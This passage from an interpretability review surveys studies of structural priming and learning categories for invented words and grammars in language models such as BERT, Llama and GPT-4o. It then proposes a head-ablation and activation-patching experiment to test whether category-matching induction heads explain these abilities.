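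Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, came closer to finding where priming happens. They gave Llama models several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the internal vector at the last sentence's verb. They averaged these vectors over ten sequences, then added the average at the verb of a new, unprimed sentence. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model towards the structure of the sentences they came from, for all 22 target verbs. Vectors from layer 10 did not do so reliably.

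The model had no earlier sentence to attend to in these runs, so it could not have been matching words against a prime. Structural priming can therefore work through a stored summary, much like a function vector, though a category-matching head might have helped create that summary. Zhou and colleagues found that their vectors did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising primes, which suggests that this part of priming depends on something else. They intervened on whole layers at one position, so the experiment does not show which heads were involved.

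### Learning the category of an invented word

Priming tests use words whose categories a model has already learned. *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (Kim and Smolensky, 2021) tested whether BERT could learn the category of a new word from a single sentence. For example, "I saw a wug run" introduces "wug" as a noun, and "that book was very dax!" introduces "dax" as an adjective. If BERT learned these categories, it should give "wug" a higher probability than "dax" in "they can find the ___", and the reverse in "it is quite ___ of you". Apart from the new words, the test sentences shared no words with the training sentences. BERT did better than chance overall, but Kim and Smolensky concluded that its ability was "still limited in several aspects".

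Kim and Smolensky used example sentences to train the new words' embeddings while keeping the rest of BERT fixed, so BERT did not learn the words from its prompt. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) omits this training from its summary, which makes the result sound like in-context learning. The experiment shows that a model can use a new word correctly once its embedding contains the right information, but not that attention can supply that information from context.

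Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, found that training had moved the embedding of "wug" towards those of known nouns, and that of "dax" towards those of known adjectives. They then created new words without any training sentences, by choosing random points in the regions that known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs occupy. BERT placed these words in suitable sentences 70 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of categories, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An embedding near those of known nouns is therefore often enough for BERT to treat a word as a noun. If attention could move a new word's vector into the same region, the induction circuit would have a category to match.

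*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) reports that models trained on an invented verb, "pilked", treated it as a verb most of the time. The researchers again trained the word's embedding and kept the version that behaved most like a verb, which biased the test towards success.

### Learning an invented grammar

An invented grammar is a stricter test because a model cannot rely on English word order. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), people and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, learned a small language with two classes of content word, each with its own marker. A valid sentence contained a marker and a word from each class, with the two pairs in either order. People almost never accepted a sentence with the wrong order or the wrong kind of word, but they struggled to learn which marker belonged to which class.

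Neither model accepted any ungrammatical sentences, but o3-mini also rejected nearly all the grammatical ones, so its correct rejections are weak evidence of what it had learned. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the grammatical sentences. The researchers conclude that both models relied on rigid strategies, but GPT-4o clearly distinguished some grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It might have learned part of the grammar or relied on similarity to the examples. A test of the probabilities a model gives to possible next words would not depend on its general tendency to accept or reject sentences.

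*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports on transformers trained on an invented language with small categories nested inside larger ones. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the words in a category to measure whether a model predicts the category, even if it can't predict the exact word. They conclude that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns. But the models learned these categories during training, so the result does not show that a trained model can learn a new category from its prompt.

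*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) examines how a learner can infer that two words may go together, even when it has never seen them together, from what usually follows each one. Its artificial grammar has three categories, each with four determiners, twelve nouns and four words that can come next. As a control, the researchers shuffled those last words among the sentences, so that each occurred as often as before but no longer gave any information about category. The same control would be useful for testing language models.

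Even a perfect score on these tests would not show which mechanism a model uses. A model could infer a category with its attention heads and then use its MLPs to predict what normally follows that category, without retrieving anything from an earlier sentence.

### An experiment to connect behaviour with heads

To find out whether induction-like heads are responsible, researchers could teach a model an invented grammar in its prompt and then intervene on individual heads. They would assign familiar nouns to two new classes at random for each prompt, so that the weights could not contain the answer. The following fragments show the idea on a small scale:

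- First class: da lamp / mo lamp / mo coin / coin fet / da fish
- Second class: ki brick / zu brick / zu glove / glove sar / ki salt

The prompt would mix the fragments and end with "fish", and the right continuation would be "fet". "Fish" and "lamp" both follow "da", "lamp" and "coin" both follow "mo", and "fet" follows "coin". No single word links "fish" to "coin", so the model has to combine several pieces of evidence. Exact matching would find the earlier "fish" and predict the slash after it. A real test would need many more examples, perhaps with as many words per category as in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*.

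In a second version, "fish" and "salt" would change places in the prompt, making "sar" the right continuation. Both versions would contain the same words, so only the class of "fish" would differ. The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Check that the model prefers the right continuation in both versions, and that this preference disappears when the researchers shuffle the continuations. If the model cannot do the task, there is no ability to explain.
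2. Measure how much each head at the final "fish" attends to words that followed other members of its class. Then patch the head's output from one version into the other. A head that carries the relevant information should move the prediction from "fet" towards "sar".
3. Remove the highest-scoring heads, but keep those that score highest for exact copying or as function vector heads. For comparison, remove the same number of other heads from the same layers.
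4. Measure the effect on the invented grammar, on priming without shared words and on copying random tokens.

The ablations in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* show that the removal step can work on invented sequences, although those sequences repeated identical tokens. Some heads may match both tokens and categories, much as a few of Feucht and colleagues' heads seem to copy both tokens and concepts. The researchers would have to report heads that match both separately.

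If removing category-matching heads impaired both priming and performance on the invented grammar but left copying intact, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If it impaired only performance on the grammar, that would suggest that priming works differently, perhaps through the kind of summary that Zhou and colleagues added to their models. If only removing exact-copying heads impaired performance, the model might reach the answer through a chain of exact matches, from "fish" to "da" to "lamp" to "mo" to "coin".

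If none of the removals had much effect, other heads might be compensating. The researchers could then test the hypothesis by replacing a head's attention with an idealised category-matching pattern, as the Redwood replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper did for exact matching. If this pattern preserved most of the head's contribution on ordinary prose, and an exact-matching pattern did not, category matching would describe well what the head does outside the invented language.
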